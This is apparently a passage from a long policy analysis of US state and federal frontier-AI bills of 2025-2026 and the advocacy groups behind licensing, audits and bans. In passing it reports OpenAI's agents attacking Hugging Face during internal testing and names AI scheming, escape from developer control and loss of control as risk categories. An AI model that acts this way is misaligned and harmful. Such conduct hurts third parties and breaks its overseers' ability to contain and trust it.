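Most of the Illinois law follows California's and New York's. It requires developers to produce safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and to file information about their ownership. Unlike New York's law, it also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the usual deadline for incident reports as 72 hours, while CSIS gives it as 15 days.

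The Future of Privacy Forum describes the Illinois audits as independent and mandatory but does not say whether the auditor judges only compliance or also whether a company's precautions are adequate. New York's original bill and the July 2025 version of SB 53 both called for compliance audits, so Illinois may well have done the same. A compliance auditor would check whether a developer had met its legal duties and kept the promises in its framework. If the hypothetical company had promised to resolve disagreements among its testers before a release, the auditor could ask for the records and see whether it had. An audit could also reveal that a company had failed to contain its experimental agents as promised.

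The value of the audits will also depend on the auditors. CSIS notes that SB 315 imposes duties on auditors as well as developers, but the state does not license auditors. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as New York's original bill would have required, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one.

The bill's timing and the existing laws in other states help explain why the audits survived in Illinois. The legislature passed the bill in the spring of 2026, soon after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. CSIS reports that the model increased concern about frontier AI even within the Trump administration, which had opposed state regulation. California and New York already required companies to write safety frameworks and report incidents, so companies would have had those compliance costs whether or not Illinois acted. Legislators could concentrate on checking whether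 the companies kept their promises.

Audits were also gaining support elsewhere. Virginia passed a law that year ordering a study of independent verification organizations, after considering a bill to license them. The bipartisan House draft, released within weeks of the Illinois vote, would have required large developers to hire such organizations. In May, Gounardes introduced a bill to add third-party verification to New York's law, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* had predicted after Hochul's signing that safety advocates would return to seek audits.

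The delay until 2028 may have made the requirement easier for companies to accept, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because California's legislature removed SB 53's audits even though they would not have started until 2030. The change in political mood after Mythos is the more plausible cause, although the timing alone does not prove it.

Michigan's H.B. 4668 also includes mandatory audits. It would cover a developer that had spent at least $5 million on a model and $100 million on computing for its models over the previous 12 months. Even a start-up with no revenue could be covered, as it would have been under the bill New York's legislature passed. The Michigan bill is more lenient about incidents, letting developers decide whether and how to report them. CSIS found in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to passing and warned that legislators might remove the audits, as California's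 had.

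## Those who kept asking for permission regimes

In 2025, while state legislators were cutting audits and release bans from their bills, several safety groups still asked governments to control who could build the most dangerous AI. A few wanted licenses. Others thought rules in one country would achieve little and wanted an international halt to development.

### Treaties, licenses and an off-switch

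The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked mainly on technical AI safety, but in 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication. In a communications strategy published that May, MIRI (2024) aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believed that "nothing less than this" would stop smarter-than-human systems with the wrong goals from destroying humanity. MIRI noted that policymakers mostly work through compromise, and it feared that bargaining would weaken safety legislation until it no longer worked.

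In a September briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) argued for an international ban on the grounds that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people, would threaten everyone no matter who built it. In its view, oversight by only the United States and a few close allies would leave the danger in place. MIRI conceded that a worldwide ban was a lot to ask, and in the meantime it wanted governments to build an "off-switch".

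Malo Bourgon of MIRI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the name "off-switch" was misleading because the mechanism would not shut down all AI, according to openparliament.ca. He said it would give governments the technical, legal and institutional means to agree to stop advancing the AI frontier, and to check that others had stopped too. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and favors an off-switch that leads to an internationally coordinated halt. An off-switch is closer to a power to block development than to licensing, since development continues until governments decide to stop it.

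PauseAI US, which organizes volunteers to lobby their representatives, asked for a global treaty banning both superintelligence and AI that matches people at most tasks until someone knew how to keep such systems safe and under human control. By 2025 the group had more than 15 local chapters and had held over 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, stayed closest to the licensing proposals of 2023. Its October 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing the development of superintelligence for 20 years and having national regulators license powerful models below that level.

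The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify. In March 2023 it organized an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Later that year it supported federal licensing, and in 2024 it backed SB 1047, which required no license. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

### The superintelligence statement

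The institute published its call on 22 October 2025, about three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. It asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser (Hardin, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

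The statement is stricter than a licensing regime because scientists' disagreement would keep the ban in place, whereas a licensing agency could approve a model while scientists were still arguing about it. But it is also much narrower, since the ban would cover only superintelligence. The hypothetical company's model falls well short of that, so the company could release it. The statement also does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how a government would recognize a training run likely to produce superintelligence. People as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice might not have signed a text that named an agency and gave it powers.

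Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both signed the statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A year earlier they had supported SB 1047, a state bill without licenses, but they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, so their support did not mean they thought it was enough. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported both the statement and Newsom's signing of new AI safety legislation.

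### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, S. 2938, on the day SB 53 became law. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, for use in commerce, would have to take part. This duty would begin when a developer took steps to start the training run. On request, developers would have to hand over the system's code, training data and weights.

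The program would run classified tests to estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators. It also covers significant harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market, which SB 53 does not. Each developer would receive a report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified.

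A developer that refused to take part could not legally sell its model, offer outsiders access to it or publish its weights. It would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. For the hypothetical company, a year of refusal would cost at least $365 million, or 18 percent of its annual revenue, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

S. 2938 would not create a licensing regime, because it sets no passing score and gives the Secretary of Energy no power to refuse a release. A developer could cooperate fully, receive a report concluding that its safeguards were unreliable, and release the model anyway. The Secretary might be able to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, since the bill does not define when a developer has done enough to comply. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) agreed that the bill granted no regulatory oversight and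 noted that it provided no new funding. But the reviewer thought the demands for information and the fines amounted to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one.

The senators clearly wanted the program to lead to permanent oversight. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for it, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and update the plan every year. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

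Licensing had been the first item in the senators' 2023 framework. Two years later, it was one of several options for the Energy Department to consider once it had test results. Newsom's experts had also argued for gathering evidence first, but under the bill the government would do its own testing instead of relying on what companies chose to publish, and there was a set date for deciding what to do with the results.

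The bill addresses some versions of the concentration objection better than others. The Secretary could change which systems it covered only if Congress passed a resolution of approval, which limits official discretion. Developers of open models could publish their weights after taking part, without guaranteeing that nobody would misuse them. However, the bill has no exemption for small companies, and a start-up that substantially modified a very large open model would face the same daily fines as OpenAI. The federal government could also come to hold copies of the country's most capable models.

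FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* noted that the senators were proposing the program while Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety. The *S. 2938* page on LegisLetter, an unofficial bill tracker, lists no action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### The Center for AI Policy after its model bill

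The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. In its launch announcement, the group said that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that it would be explicit with policymakers about the risk of extinction.

After publishing its permit bill in April 2024, the Center took it to Congress. By May 2025 its staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, according to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe. The Center never had more than ten full-time employees, and two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress. Three offices accepted its edits to bills they were drafting, though none of those bills passed. The Center also endorsed about a dozen milder bills, such as one to help laboratories screen the customers who buy their synthetic DNA.

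In April 2025 the Center rewrote its bill to appeal to Republicans. The new version relied more on private auditors and less on a government bureaucracy, the part of the proposal that critics of state power disliked most. A small federal office could still have blocked any release if an audit did not satisfy it. Green-Lowe gave a political reason for the rewrite and did not say that the critics had persuaded him.

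Green-Lowe also explained why the Center asked Congress for permits rather than a pause. When its lobbyists mentioned a pause, congressional staff gave them "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. When they talked about mandatory audits, the staff invited them back. Green-Lowe thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce it, but he saw no way to help bring one about. He would rather make some progress toward a marginally helpful law than none toward the best one.

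In 2024 several donors wrote the Center six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Green-Lowe asked for funding from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others, including MIRI, and all of them turned the Center down. It needed about $133,000 a month, had $150,000 left in May, and closed later that year.

The funders gave Green-Lowe only general reasons. Some considered other projects more promising, some had stopped believing that politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that the Center was not worth funding. One major donor tried to estimate how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe did not see why this counted against the Center, since its bill was less likely to pass than others but would do much more good. But a donor who gives more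 weight to the chance of passage will tend to fund groups that propose modest bills.

Other explanations had little to do with policy. The Center had hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that did not suit them. Its co-founder, Thomas Larsen, left in the spring of 2024, partly because he found political change harder than he had expected. Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Green-Lowe published his appeal, suspected that funders with ties to AI companies did not want to slow those companies down, though Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded the Center. Nobody has shown that donors abandoned it because it wanted permits.

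The Center's closure still affected what the movement was asking for. Former staff knew of no other advocacy group drafting legislation as ambitious. One planned to donate to the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, while saving money for a possible successor to the Center. A movement's demands can become milder this way even if no one decides that the stronger ones were wrong.

### Three researchers for every advocate

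Green-Lowe thought the Center's troubles were part of a wider problem. In seven essays, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that the movement spent far too much on studying policy and too little on persuading politicians to adopt it. He estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers in AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

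He got these figures by going through the public websites of organizations he knew and looking up some people on LinkedIn. He counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate, split managers' time between the two groups, and divided support staff in proportion. He left out technical researchers, government employees and most people working in Britain. He also excluded his own staff of ten, because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1.

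Many of these classifications were quick judgments. Green-Lowe did not publish the list, partly because some organizations prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with specific questions. He also considered the objection that researchers do some lobbying. He calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if every researcher spent a tenth of their time lobbying and was half as effective per hour as a professional.

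The count is plausible, but it does not show what the right ratio would be. To argue for a ratio, Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors on a building site, where a surveyor is worth hiring for 1,000 builders but not for two. The comparison assumes that research matters only when advocates use it. Yet the report by Newsom's experts, most of them academics, did more to shape SB 53 than many lobbying campaigns could have. It helped that Wiener already had a bill to amend, sponsored by three advocacy groups.

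*An Activist View of AI Governance* also complains of "orphaned" policies, ideas that researchers had proposed but nobody had turned into usable text or promoted to officials. Green-Lowe described eleven, including an international hotline for AI emergencies, a waiver that would let companies discuss safety standards without fear of antitrust prosecution, and mandatory insurance for AI developers, for which nobody had settled the minimum coverage. When a reader asked whether transparency requirements were orphans too, the reply listed three bills already in Congress. Disclosure had an advantage over many rival ideas because legislators already had text to work from.

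Green-Lowe blamed the funders' backgrounds for the imbalance. Using LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, he counted the equivalent of 19 academic-style researchers and five political experts at five large funders of AI safety. He considered only one person a definite political expert, and the rest of that total was partial credit for people with some political experience.

One commenter replied that Open Philanthropy consulted many people with policy experience and had helped to found a Washington think tank. The commenter added that its core team had only about ten people, and that a political veteran who also met its other requirements would be extremely hard to find. Green-Lowe answered that most think-tank staff are researchers, not people who have run campaigns or lobbied. Another commenter was reluctant to second-guess so many funders, because funders often know things about an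 organization that they cannot say publicly. Green-Lowe accepted that this could be a good reason to refuse a grant, but said that no funder had given him any such details. A grant manager who read a draft of his essay on funders warned that public complaints could make it harder for funders to recruit the political experts he wanted them to hire.

### A published plan and a failed bill

All these groups could object to disclosure laws on the grounds that a published plan does not stop a dangerous model. Under SB 53, a company can report serious doubts about its safeguards and still release the model if its own framework allows it.

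The objection is stronger if MIRI is right about the danger. Supporters of disclosure expect governments to learn from the evidence and write better rules later. Legislators often learn most from accidents, but no one would survive to learn from an accident that killed everyone. By this reasoning a national licensing regime would fail too, unless other countries also stopped. Governments would have time to learn from smaller disasters, such as a pandemic that kills millions, and even weak rules might prevent some of them. Green-Lowe relied on this point himself when critics said that his bill would soon be obsolete.

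The obvious reply is that a failed bill does not stop a dangerous model either. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, S. 2938 went to a committee, and Congress has never passed the Center's permit proposal, while companies in California now have to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Green-Lowe had used the same argument against a pause. Anyone can use it to defend the strongest law they think can pass, so it doesn't help much to resolve disputes between people who disagree about what can pass.

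Policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a defeat could also do damage. When even California would not enact a fairly modest safety bill, he reasoned, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for such bills was weak. Green-Lowe answered that any serious bill would draw opposition, because four large technology companies employed 299 federal lobbyists between them, some of whom were bound to notice it. A commenter who worked in government relations thought this exaggerated the conflict, since most of those lobbyists worked on other issues. One firm had even represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024.

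Green-Lowe had a better argument for drafting bills that were unlikely to pass. He thought advocates had wasted the alarm of spring 2023 because they had neither a concrete proposal nor a network in Congress to support it. The Center planned to have both ready for the next crisis, when members might suddenly want a strong law. It closed less than a year before Anthropic's Mythos model caused new alarm in Washington in April 2026.

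## The federal bills of 2026 that would let government block a model

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations told Senate leaders that the transparency AI companies had offered would "continue to fall short if it is not paired with binding federal standards". Two of the organizations, Encode and the Secure AI Project, had sponsored SB 53 the year before. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued for transparency in TIME in 2024, signed as an individual.

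The signatories said a federal law should, at minimum, include government-set standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws. They also wanted more examination of models before companies deployed them. They listed whistleblower protection, a central part of SB 53, only among other measures that deserved attention.

The letter left the Senate to decide whether the government would enforce a safety standard by fining a company after a release, going to court or refusing permission beforehand. It did not ask for licenses, or explicitly for the power to block a model.

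Advocates and senators also continued to propose disclosure rules. In October, ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

The Senate was already discussing stronger powers when it received the letter. Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. According to Stan, the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. They also planned to override state AI laws, a step the coalition opposed.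 The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

### What the proposals would do

By early December Congress had not passed any of these proposals, but several new ones went further than the Senate talks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

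The table also covers a proposed ban on superintelligence, Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' plan. Cells are blank where the terms are unclear.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who sets the standard | Who can block a model, and on what showing | Court review | State laws | Size thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Outside auditors; for very large developers, also licensed verification organizations | Under Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, once an order is final | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents (the revised version spares stronger state laws) | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion |
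| MONITOR Act | | Commerce regulator | Government, by withholding approval | | Spares stronger state laws | |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce regulator | Government, if a model poses a serious and immediate danger | | Spares stronger state laws | |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New cabinet-level agency | The same agency | Bans superintelligence outright; pauses advanced AI until the agency has rules | | | |
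| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | | Government, by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, before a model is blocked | Overrides some state laws | |
| Senate negotiators' plan, September | In dispute | | Government; showing undecided | Yes | Overrides state AI laws | Most capable models only |

The FRONTIER Act is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in December, and Anthropic's text was a suggestion to Congress. MeriTalk wrote that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the superintelligence ban on 3 September, while Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported only that he announced it.

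### The FRONTIER Act and state laws

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in early June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Much of the criticism concerned preemption. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption, according to ArcaMax. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so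 far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considered this fast for Congress. The bill limited preemption to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but this narrower preemption had no end date. Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

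The bill's earlier version would have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, but oddly, it might still have let them ban unreasonably risky releases, as New York's legislature had tried to do, because such bans were not among the three subjects it preempted. A court might have read the bill differently. The revised version avoids this problem because, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, it does not preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

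The July bill's disclosure rules also went further than SB 53's. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas California sets none. Companies would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. A violation could be fined up to $1 million for each day it lasted.

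That attack also led to calls to strengthen the bill. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, asked for language on containing models and for a committee vote in September, as Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### How the government would block a model

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce concluded that the hypothetical company's model, the one that could coach a novice through parts of making a pathogen, posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the July text, the process would have two stages:

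1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. It has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. While the provisional order is in force, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, based on a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

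Either order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary might, for example, let the company keep selling the model to businesses but stop it from offering biology help to the public. Violating an order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A company that ignored a final order for 90 days could owe up to $900 million, or 45 percent of its annual revenue. People who willfully violated the final order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

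The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because a risk can be present even when no disaster is impending. The Secretary could therefore argue that unreliable safeguards create a present risk even if no terrorist is yet using the model, though a judge might require something more urgent.

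An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the company could not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, so it could not recall weights that strangers had already downloaded. The government would still have to block an openly released model before its release to do much good, which is the argument supporters of licensing made in 2023.

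The bill would also bar federal officials, including the President, from limiting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Officials could still act on other grounds if another law allowed it. A company could sue over an informal demand to withhold a model because of such a risk.

### Independent verification organizations

The July bill would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private assessor that judges whether their precautions are adequate.

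To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would decide whether the plan was adequate. The government would set minimum requirements but leave many technical choices to these private assessors, which could each use different tests.

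An IVO would assess each client company at least every six months, and the assessment would include the risks from models the company used only internally. The IVO would send its report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. If new information undermined an earlier assessment, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

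Under the bill, a developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. For example, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $10 billion. Someone who thinks no company should take that chance would want a fixed limit on risk, which the bill lacks. Estimates of both benefits and risk would also be very uncertain, and a company has a strong incentive to be optimistic about its product's benefits.

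The bill does not itself require a company to follow an IVO's recommendations, though the Under Secretary could write rules about when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO would have to rely mainly on criticism in its published reports unless it found an imminent danger to refer to the Secretary.

#### Licensing an assessor and licensing a developer

Licensing assessors gives officials influence over who judges a model, while licensing developers lets officials decide who may build or release one. If an agency refuses a developer's application, the model stays off the market. Developers can keep selling their models after the Under Secretary refuses an IVO's application, because they can hire another IVO.

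A slow agency would hold up releases under a developer licensing regime but leave them unchecked under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the government licenses the first IVO that has room for clients. The licensing rules could take 180 days, so even if the government licensed an IVO the day they came out, very large developers might not have to hire one until about 18 months after the bill became law.

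IVOs would have conflicting incentives. A lenient one might attract clients, but it could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That would give it a reason to report doubts, perhaps even minor ones. But the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their willful misconduct.

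Andrew Freedman of the policy group Fathom welcomed the prospect of "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. But that market would have very few customers. Commenting on another framework that relied on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five and suggested that government assessment could be faster and more independent. An IVO that earned equal fees from five laboratories would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one of them. The July bill would at least require Congress's auditors to report every year on the IVO market and its independence.

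### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft

Schiff's MONITOR Act would bring back licensing by requiring developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Prior approval is a much stronger measure than the one Schiff had supported in September. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and said the law should require them.

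If a company's testers disagreed about its safeguards, MONITOR would keep the model off the market until the government was convinced. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify stopping the release. Schiff proposed licensing outright, which went further than S. 2938 and further than the coalition's request in September.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. In November they published an outline that includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs described the proposal as a floor for state laws. Beyer said they were still asking experts for advice on the text.

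The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and limit the pace of AI development. Evaluators inside a company can examine a model before anyone outside has access to it, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. But evaluators who rely on a company's engineers every day may become reluctant to challenge them.

Limits on pace address a different danger, which is that AI systems could improve faster than anyone can test them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a July statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office presents as a response to that statement, would take a milder first step by having the federal Center for AI Standards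 and Innovation track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligent system. People who violated the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

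The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than MIRI did. Its definition covers systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An official could argue that some models on sale in late 2026 already fit this definition, and the agency would then have to oversee their destruction. A company would need to know which tasks counted, and how many, before it could tell whether its model was legal.

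### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would give the government a more limited power to block models. Officials could act only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers. These details come from Politico's 16 October report, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

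Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk to it within 72 hours. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that evaluators would not need licenses and that the government would have to prove the danger to a court before blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block a model first, leaving the company to sue afterward. The time a court case takes could be decisive if a model were helping someone plan an attack that week.

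Some critics accused the draft of letting technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), but SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures as the draft, 50 people and $1 billion. The draft would also let laboratories pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Critics had reason to worry about this, though the FRONTIER Act allows the same arrangement for its compliance audits.

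Hashim made a more serious criticism, that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release and that passing it could prevent Congress from enacting something stronger later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* noted that the Commerce Department would effectively become the only agency able to stop a model. The July FRONTIER Act also closes off other ways for the government to stop a model, but it gives the Secretary faster powers.

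Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had been making since June. After the criticism, it conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### The White House's voluntary accord

While Congress debated, the Trump administration relied on voluntary arrangements. It reached an agreement with AI companies on 29 September 2026, two weeks after the coalition warned senators that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force later set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

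Congress could not have come close to meeting that deadline. Even if the July FRONTIER Act had become law in December 2026, large developers would have had until December 2027 to hire their auditors. A voluntary system can also change quickly as models improve. But a future administration can abandon it just as quickly, and a company that ignores the deadline breaks no law.

The administration's approach may be less voluntary than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalize what the administration already does. A company that waits for officials to approve a model before releasing it faces much the same delay as under a license, but without the protections a statute could provide, such as a deadline for a decision, written reasons and an appeal.

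### The concentration objection in 2026

The White House did not publish its rules for reviewing models, and critics complained that only large companies had seen them. This revived the 2023 concern that a few established companies would control access to the market, even though Congress had not created a licensing agency. Large companies that know the rules can plan their tests around them and suggest changes, while a newcomer may learn what officials expect only after it has trained a model.

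The complaint does not show that large companies wrote the rules or that officials used them to favor anyone. Some secrecy is also justified, because publishing a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could reveal to an attacker which capabilities matter. But officials can explain what a review covers, the deadlines and the right of appeal without revealing the test questions. The bills contain three possible answers to the objection.

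#### Size thresholds

Size thresholds protect small companies from most of the costs. If the FRONTIER Act's audits and paperwork cost a developer $5 million a year, the total over three years would be $15 million. That is 1.5 percent of the AI spending of a company just above the $1 billion threshold. Smaller companies would avoid the audits, but any company with a frontier model would still have to publish reports on it.

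But, as under SB 53, a start-up that had spent $3 billion with no revenue would not need a safety framework, because the July bill requires a company to pass both thresholds. It would not need an audit either. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheap models became dangerous.

The thresholds also do not apply to emergency orders, which can be issued to any developer of a frontier model. This makes sense for safety, but a 90-day suspension could bankrupt a start-up with a single product, while a large company could keep selling its other models.

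#### Court review

Court review makes it harder for an official to punish a company for its politics or to favor a competitor. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons for final orders and gives companies access to the information behind an order. A company could then argue in court that the Secretary had treated similar models differently.

The bill's review process has gaps, though. Courts could not hear a challenge to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary could choose the officer who runs the administrative hearing before then. The bill requires the Secretary to notify Congress of provisional orders within three days, but it requires publication only of final ones. An official could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without publicly explaining why or facing an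 ordinary court challenge, but could not reissue the provisional order on the same facts.

After that, a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would have trouble applying that test to a close technical question, such as how reliably a model refuses to discuss pathogens. An order based on weak evidence might survive if the Secretary explained it well enough.

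#### Public standards

Public standards would most directly address the complaint about the White House's rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to publish proposed rules for safety frameworks and consider comments before adopting them. Large companies would no longer have exclusive knowledge of the rules, because start-ups, open-source developers and the companies' critics could read them too. The large companies would still have more lawyers to write comments.

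The bill is less demanding about the standard for blocking a model. If the Secretary has published methods for judging a risk, the Secretary must apply them before issuing a final order, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any. Companies may therefore not know in advance which test result would lead to an order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raised a similar concern that California and federal proposals for emergency shutdowns left their triggers undefined.

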